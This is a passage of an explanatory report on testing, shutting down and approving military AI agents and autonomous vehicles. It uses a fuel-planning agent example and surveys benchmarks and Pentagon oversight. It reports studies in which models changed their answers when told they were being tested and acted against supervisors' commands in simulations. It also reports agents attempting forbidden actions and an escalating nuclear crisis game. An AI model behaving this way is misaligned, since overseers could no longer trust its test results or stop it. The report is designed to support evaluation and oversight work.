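An agent's operating limits therefore have to be defined mainly by its job. They can specify which forces the agent plans for, how many hours ahead it plans, which sources and tools it may use, and how old its data may be. Software can check most of these limits during a mission, even if nobody knows exactly what the enemy is doing.

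### A test of a planning agent

Suppose a brigade wants an agent to draft routes and times for the next 12 hours of fuel deliveries to its patrol vehicles. The agent may read maps, road reports and vehicle positions, calculate fuel needs and save a draft, but it may not send orders or change other units' records. It must hand the decision to the duty officer if a route depends on disputed information or the vehicle positions are more than 30 minutes old.

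In the test, the shortest route crosses a bridge. Engineers report that the bridge is open, while a drone crew reports that it has collapsed. In some runs the position feed also stops, although the last known positions stay on the map. The team could proceed like this:

1. It fixes the model version, the tools and the agent's starting notes, and runs each variant of the scenario 60 times. A script answers for the duty officer.
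2. It blocks forbidden actions at the point where the agent's text becomes a tool call, and counts the attempts.
3. It logs every tool call and its result, so that it can replay a run with one item changed.
4. It scores the final plan and the steps separately.
5. It repeats the test with other places, units and wording, because 60 runs of one scenario reveal little about the next.

With invented figures, the results might look like this:

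| Information | Runs | Final plan works | Handed decision to officer | Tried a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and consistent | 60 | 57 | 4 | 0 |
| Contradictory bridge reports | 60 | 48 | 39 | 1 |
| Missing position feed | 60 | 51 | 45 | 0 |
| Both problems | 60 | 37 | 31 | 3 |

The four handovers in the first row were unnecessary. In the second row, the agent produced a workable plan at least nine times without asking the officer, by picking one of the two reports and happening to be right. A team that scored only the final plan would record 80% success, but the agent followed the handover rule 65% of the time.

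If the agent makes no forbidden attempts in 60 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the 3/*n* rule. A written instruction to the model is therefore not enough, and the software that controls the tools should enforce the ban on sending orders. Software can also enforce the 30-minute rule by reading time stamps. It can't as easily detect contradictions between differently worded reports, so the team has to measure how often the agent detects them.

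Repeated runs also provide a baseline for detecting later changes in the agent. Suppose a month later the agent hands over the bridge decision in 33 of 60 runs instead of 39. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if the agent had not changed. With 400 runs each time, the same ten-point drop would be hard to explain by chance.

People are slow to read hundreds of logs, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which no such judge did well on every type of task. In another, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90%. The team should therefore use the tool log to score what the agent did, and have officers check a sample. The team can also test the plan in simulation. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system that runs plans against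 a simulated enemy, partly because evaluating the text alone is less reliable.

If several agents share the work, testers can put a wrong fuel figure in a message between two of them and record how far it spreads before something rejects it.

### Stopping an agent and returning its work

Closing the program may not stop what an agent has started. Suppose the fuel agent also has permission to book trucks and edit a shared schedule. When the officer stops it, it has passed tasks to three other agents, queued 12 bookings and changed five entries in the schedule. A safe shutdown would have four steps:

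1. **Revoke permissions.** The systems that hold the data and tools stop accepting requests from the agent and from the three agents it gave tasks to. Testers can pause one of those agents, revoke its access, restart it and check that its next request fails.
2. **Halt queued actions.** The bookings may be waiting in another computer, which will send them unless somebody cancels them there. Testers count how many go out after the stop command.
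3. **Undo changes.** Restoring an old copy of the schedule would also erase edits that officers have made since, so the system should reverse the agent's five changes individually and flag any that people have already acted on. It can't recall a truck that has left, so an officer has to issue a new order.
4. **Return the work.** The staff receive the latest draft, its sources, the unanswered questions, and a list of actions that the agent completed, cancelled or reversed.

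*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that language models have sometimes acted against a supervisor's commands in simulations, so none of these steps should depend on the model obeying commands.

False information is harder to remove than a booking. If engineers withdraw their report that the bridge is open, the agent may delete the report but keep the summary "northern route clear", which other agents may have copied. Richard and colleagues describe methods that record which conclusions came from which report and repair those conclusions after a correction, but damage can continue until every copy has changed. Testers can withdraw a report, request a new plan after five minutes and again after an hour, and check whether either plan still relies on the report.

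The agent also needs a fallback for when it loses a data feed or the model behind it. It could keep the last plan an officer approved, mark it with its age, and stop issuing updates. To test whether the work the agent hands back is usable, the team can give it to an officer who has not seen it and time how long she takes to produce a correct plan by hand. If that takes her 40 minutes, but starting from nothing takes 30, the handover has slowed the planning.

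### Recent evaluations

The most favourable military result comes from DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment in September 2025. Software and military personnel proposed solutions to problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, and that software could produce options in under a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable.

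The comparison favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the problems lay outside the participants' normal training, and that the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data for it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Results may also change quickly between versions of a tool. In an earlier round, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

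Models do less well when they have to work out what the problem is. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, in which a staff identifies its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before proposing a plan. Each of the ten scenarios contained ten to twelve documents, some with unconfirmed or conflicting reports. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and a language model graded the models' briefs against them.

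The best model met 62% of the requirements. Across the main test, models included 58% of the required points that a single document stated, but only 33% of those they had to infer. About 60% of the failures were omissions, which are hard for an officer to spot because no sentence is wrong. The briefs also contained about four listed mistakes each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so 62% might be better or worse than a real staff would achieve. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the results are fairly current. Fable's content filter cut off nine briefs mid-sentence without a refusal message, and a headquarters would need a fallback for such failures.

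Contradictory reports may impair a language model's performance more than missing ones. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, scored 0.84 out of 1 with full information, 0.74 with 40% of the information missing, and 0.48 with 40% contradicted. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction. Small models that could run on a laptop complied with the law of armed conflict in 31% to 39% of cases, compared with 92% for Opus, and compressing them further lowered their compliance. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the scores may be out of date, but current agents should be tested under the same conditions.

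Deadlines can also change a model's behaviour. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines had different storylines, which may explain part of the difference. These models are old, and they were playing leaders instead of advising them, so the percentages don't predict what a current planning agent would recommend. The results are still a good reason to run the same scenario with and without a time limit.

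A model may also behave differently when its input indicates that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, how willing they were to start a war under 32 sets of conditions. When told in one added sentence that they were being tested for alignment with human values, all 20 became less willing, and their average willingness fell from 21 to 7 out of 100. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but on those of only eight with it. The fuel agent's test should therefore look like an ordinary shift, and the team should repeat some runs after telling the agent that it is being tested, to see whether its behaviour changes.

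## The fielding decision and testing after it

At the end of a test programme, an official has to decide whether soldiers may use the vehicle, and for what. The team may have thousands of test results by then. An assurance case helps the official judge them by setting out which results support each claim about the vehicle, the assumptions behind it and any evidence against it.

### An assurance case for one claim

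In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense advises teams to start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims that evidence can support directly. It also advises them to record and answer "defeaters", which are challenges to a claim.

Take the claim that the patrol vehicle stays within its area after losing its command link. With invented results, the case might look like this:

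| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognises the loss within five seconds | 299 link cuts without a failure | The link fails completely | With an intermittent link, it took up to 40 seconds in 3 of 50 runs |
| It knows where it is | Its true position was within the reported margin in 96% of checks | Nobody is sending false satellite signals | A false signal shifted its position by 60 m before it noticed |
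| It can stop before the boundary | A proof of the monitor's logic; 120 braking runs on dry roads | The brakes achieve 3 m/s² | On wet clay, it crossed the boundary in 4 of 20 runs |
| Its way back is inside the area | 30 live returns and 100 simulated ones | The outward route is still passable | It once left the area to avoid a fallen tree |

The wet clay result is probably the most serious, because rain is common and can cause the failure without any enemy action. The team could limit the claim to dry roads, but then the vehicle would be of little use in a wet country. It could instead limit the speed in rain to 10.9 m/s, as in the monitor example. That limit needs its own trials, and it depends on someone noticing when the road is wet.

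Doubts about the smaller claims can add up. If the team is 95% confident in each of the four, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%. The Department of Defense warns that overall confidence in an assurance case is hard to assess, and that building and maintaining one takes considerable time and money.

Another weakness is that the people who write the case usually want the vehicle approved and can find some evidence for almost any claim. An army can reduce this problem by having people who gain nothing from approval search for defeaters, and requiring the case to include every failed run.

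### Approval task by task

Officials do not have to accept or reject the whole vehicle. Under task-based certification, which the Department of Defense recommends, they approve a system for particular tasks and add others as it improves, much as soldiers qualify for one job at a time. They withhold approval for any task on which the system has not proved trustworthy enough. For the patrol vehicle, the decision might be:

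| Task | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to the patrol area | Approved | Mapped roads; up to 15 m/s when dry and 10.9 m/s when wet |
| Reporting tanks by day | Approved | Visibility of at least 2 km |
| Reporting tanks at dusk | Approved for six months | Visibility of at least 1 km; an analyst checks every report |
| Returning alone after a lost link | Approved for training areas only | Engineers must first correct the detour fault |
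| Firing at tanks | Withheld | New trials in smoke and among civilian vehicles |

Testers can't assume that a learned system has any ability they have not tested. The comparison with soldiers can mislead here, because an instructor who passes a soldier on one truck can assume that she will also recognise a closed road. Tasks can also interfere with each other, so the team has to test them together. For example, a vehicle that drives and reports well in separate tests may do both badly if the two programs compete for the same computer.

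A unit under fire might use the vehicle for any task it can do, including tasks its certificate doesn't allow. Software can lock those tasks, though a lock could also deny soldiers a function they urgently need. The lock seems worth that risk for firing.

Some risk remains in every approved task, and the Department of Defense advises programmes to document before deployment how much they will tolerate. This risk is easier to judge as a number of events than as a percentage. Suppose the team has shown that the vehicle stays in its area after at least 99% of link losses. If an army has 40 vehicles and each loses its link twice a week, there will be 4,160 losses a year, and a vehicle could leave its area about 42 times. An official who would accept a 1% failure rate might not accept 42 failures a year. The person who accepts the risk should be accountable for what happens in the field, and preferably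 not for the delivery date.

Conditional fielding limits the risk while the army learns more. The army could, for example, give ten vehicles to one unit for six months. The approval would end automatically unless testers reviewed the results and renewed it, because a temporary approval without an end date can easily become permanent.

Testing has to continue after fielding because many of the most harmful failures are very rare and may not appear earlier. The guidebook recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and teams that try to make the fielded system fail. This work takes staff and money, may interrupt operations, and creates data that the army has to protect.

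### What reopens the decision

A change can invalidate some of the evidence and leave the rest intact. The assurance case helps here because the team can trace a change to every claim that depends on it:

| Change | Evidence that usually still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the classifier | Braking and the stop button | Accuracy throughout the envelope; alarms for unfamiliar inputs; operators' trust |
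| New camera | Braking and the stop button | Everything that depends on images; the computer's response time |
| New region | The stop button's circuits | Accuracy, maps, radio range, and braking on local ground |
| New threat | Performance where the threat is absent | Trials against the enemy's new method |

A new region or threat may require new tests even if the software has not changed. The Department of Defense gives the example of an aircraft that navigates by GPS and was designed for surveillance in a low-intensity conflict. An army might later need it in a larger war in which GPS does not work. A vehicle designed for well-marked American roads might have to drive on the left in Britain.

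Some future systems may also change themselves by learning in the field. In another of the guidebook's examples, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. It might then refuse to cross a ploughed field. As it keeps learning, such a system can lose skills it seldom uses, including ones that matter greatly in rare situations. A simple precaution is to stop the vehicle from learning in the field and send its data to engineers, who can test a new version before release. However, the vehicle would then adapt more slowly to the enemy.

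Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review after a substantial change to an autonomous weapon, but testers should check whether their evidence still applies without waiting for that review.

### Fast updates and valid evidence

An updated version's overall score on regression tests can hide serious new errors. For example, the old classifier might label 9,500 of 10,000 images correctly and the new one 9,560. The new version may have corrected 210 errors and introduced 150 others. If 120 of the new errors are buses labeled as tanks at dusk, the update is worse for an armed vehicle despite its higher score. The test report should therefore list every kind of image that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

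Engineers can reduce retesting with code isolation, which separates critical software, such as the boundary monitor and the stop system, from the rest so that a fault in one part is less likely to affect the other. According to the Department of Defense, testers can then examine changes to critical software thoroughly and other changes more quickly. The separation costs more at first and needs a modular design, so it is hard to add to an existing vehicle.

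Deciding which components are critical is difficult. Isolation may stop a crash in the classifier from disabling the brakes, but a wrong label can still cause harm. On an unarmed scout, engineers might reasonably treat the classifier as less critical than the brakes. If the same classifier chooses targets for a gun, it needs the full set of tests after every retraining.

A longer test is worthwhile only if it is expected to prevent more harm than the delay causes. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, a one-day test catches 80% of these faults, and a ten-day test catches 95%. The longer test reduces the chance of fielding a faulty update by 1.5 percentage points, from 2% to 0.5%, but the unit has to use the old version for nine more days. The longer test is therefore worth the wait only if a faulty update would do more than 600 times as much harm as one more day with the old version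 (9 ÷ 0.015 = 600).

If the old version misses most tanks under the enemy's new netting, each day of delay does serious harm, and the one-day test may be enough for a scout. For an armed vehicle near civilians, a faulty update could easily be more than 600 times as harmful as another day's wait. An army could also disable the vehicle's gun and release the update for scouting while the longer test continues.

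### Drift and return to an earlier version

Even an unmodified classifier can become less accurate as the seasons, the vehicles on the road and the enemy's methods change. This gradual decline, called drift, is hard to measure in the field because nobody has a list of correct answers. The army can watch for indirect signs, such as how often analysts reject the vehicle's reports.

Suppose analysts check 200 reports a week and normally reject 3%, or six. If 14 or more rejections in a week trigger an investigation, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in six years. But if the true rejection rate doubles to 6%, an investigation will start after about three weeks on average. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but would cause more false alarms.

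This method detects only false reports, because a tank the vehicle misses produces no report for an analyst to reject. The army can check for missed tanks by regularly parking its own tanks, or captured ones, where patrols will pass them.

When monitoring reveals a bad update, the unit needs a way to roll back to the earlier version. The old software may no longer work with a new map or camera, so the team should test the rollback before releasing each update. It should also rehearse a rollback with the whole fleet and time it. Vehicles without a radio link will keep the faulty version until someone reaches them, so operators need to see which version each vehicle is running.

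Rollback also restores the old version's weaknesses. If the update taught the classifier to recognise tanks under new netting, removing the update makes the netting effective again. The unit may then have to choose between two versions with known faults, and the right choice could differ between scouts and armed vehicles.

Releasing an update to a few vehicles first limits the harm it can do. If four of 40 vehicles receive it and each makes five drives a day, the army gets 140 drives in a week. A fault that occurs in one drive in 100 then has a 76% chance of appearing at least once before the other 36 vehicles receive the update. However, a week of drives in July will not reveal a fault that occurs only in snow.

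### What Pentagon projects do

It is unclear how many military projects follow this kind of practice. For *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Eisner reported that officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use, and that officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that officials on four projects had not identified operational risks and that officials on seven expected monitoring.

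The six projects with known risks may not be the most worrying, because their teams have at least looked for problems. The survey figures don't show whether the other four teams looked and found nothing or hadn't looked. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain the uncertainty about monitoring. But a team should settle how it will monitor a vehicle early, because an army can do so only if engineers have built in the necessary logs and data links.

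The survey ran from June to August 2025, and GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot show how common these problems are. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher.

The division that supports responsible AI across the department had filled only three of its ten posts by that month. A council for resolving problems between offices did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on both, but Eisner reported that the Pentagon had not carried them out by 22 October 2026.

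DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers weapons in general, with or without AI. The office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, results similar to those of the previous nine years. Testing fell short partly because some systems were fielded before operational tests and some tested versions differed from those that units received. In ten of its 28 system reports, the office lacked the data for a full assessment.

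The results for the systems that it could assess were mixed:

| Judgement | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in its missions | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable for use, including reliability, safety and training | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Able to survive enemy threats | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

These numbers are too small to prove a trend. Even if nothing had changed since the earlier years, a group of 11 systems would contain four or fewer effective ones about 20% of the time.

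The office has since had less capacity to find such problems. GAO reported that the office's authorised civilian posts for land and expeditionary warfare, the area that would probably include the patrol vehicle, fell from 19 in May 2025 to five in January 2026. The total cut may have been larger than GAO's table shows. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised posts before the reorganisation, while those in the table add up to 89.

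The patrol vehicle might not be on the office's oversight list. According to Defense News, the list in February 2026 included 15 of about 110 projects on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for developing and buying equipment. Test office staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire testing. The services still have their own testers, so a project without the office's oversight may still be tested.

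### The dispute over speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that delay is the greater danger. In a January 2026 speech quoted by Eisner, he said the risk of moving too slowly outweighed the effects of "imperfect alignment". In November 2025 he had said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Defense News. In his memo on the test office, he argued that the functions he was removing slowed delivery of the best systems to troops, Air Force Times reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*.

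He is right that weapons take too long to arrive. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, compared with ten years for 82 programmes in 2019. Soldiers also face danger during that time. If the alternative to an imperfect scout vehicle is a patrol on foot, waiting for a better vehicle could get soldiers killed.

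Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to the test office "reckless and damaging" and warned that they could expose troops to untested systems. GAO also questions whether testing is the main cause of delay. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in tests, but GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it reveals that the original plan was unrealistic. Cancelling the test would leave the fault in the system for a unit to discover after fielding.

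Hegseth's exchange of one risk for another makes sense when the risk accepted is financial. The army could order 50 vehicles before knowing whether they work and lose the money if they don't. The exchange makes less sense for undiscovered faults, because a fault in a fielded weapon is itself an operational risk. The leadership's case is therefore strongest for cheap, unarmed equipment that a unit can stop using, and weakest for weapons whose first serious failure could kill civilians or friendly troops.

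### Proposals for faster testing

Some delay comes from how testing is organised, and militaries could reduce it without weakening the evidence. Air Force officials told GAO that testers had historically not shared their findings with programmes until the final report was signed. Telling developers about a fault on the day of the test would save time with almost no drawback.

More broadly, GAO proposed in December 2025 that programmes involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles, make more use of digital models of the weapon, and ask users for feedback throughout. It found no evidence that the eight programmes it examined had implemented these practices. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

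Early involvement can compromise testers' independence. A tester who has spent three years helping to design a vehicle may find it hard to fail it, and developers who see every result may tune the system to the test. A programme can avoid much of this by having some testers work with the developers while others hold the independent dataset and run the final trials.

DOT&E wants to combine contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to use data from the first units that receive a system. This would avoid repeating drives the contractor has already done properly. But contractors may choose favourable conditions, so government testers need to help plan the drives and have access to all the results, including failures.

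Another approach is to start only with technology that already works. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) concludes that requiring mature technologies could speed up delivery. This approach suits the vehicle's brakes and radio better than its classifier, which may work well until the enemy changes its camouflage. The army could use proven parts for everything else and concentrate its testing on the classifier.

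These proposals could improve both speed and safety, but most need more skilled testers early in a programme, and the Pentagon has been cutting its test office. Digital models also need validation before they can replace live trials. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E rejected one overall test strategy and one test plan because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their simulations.
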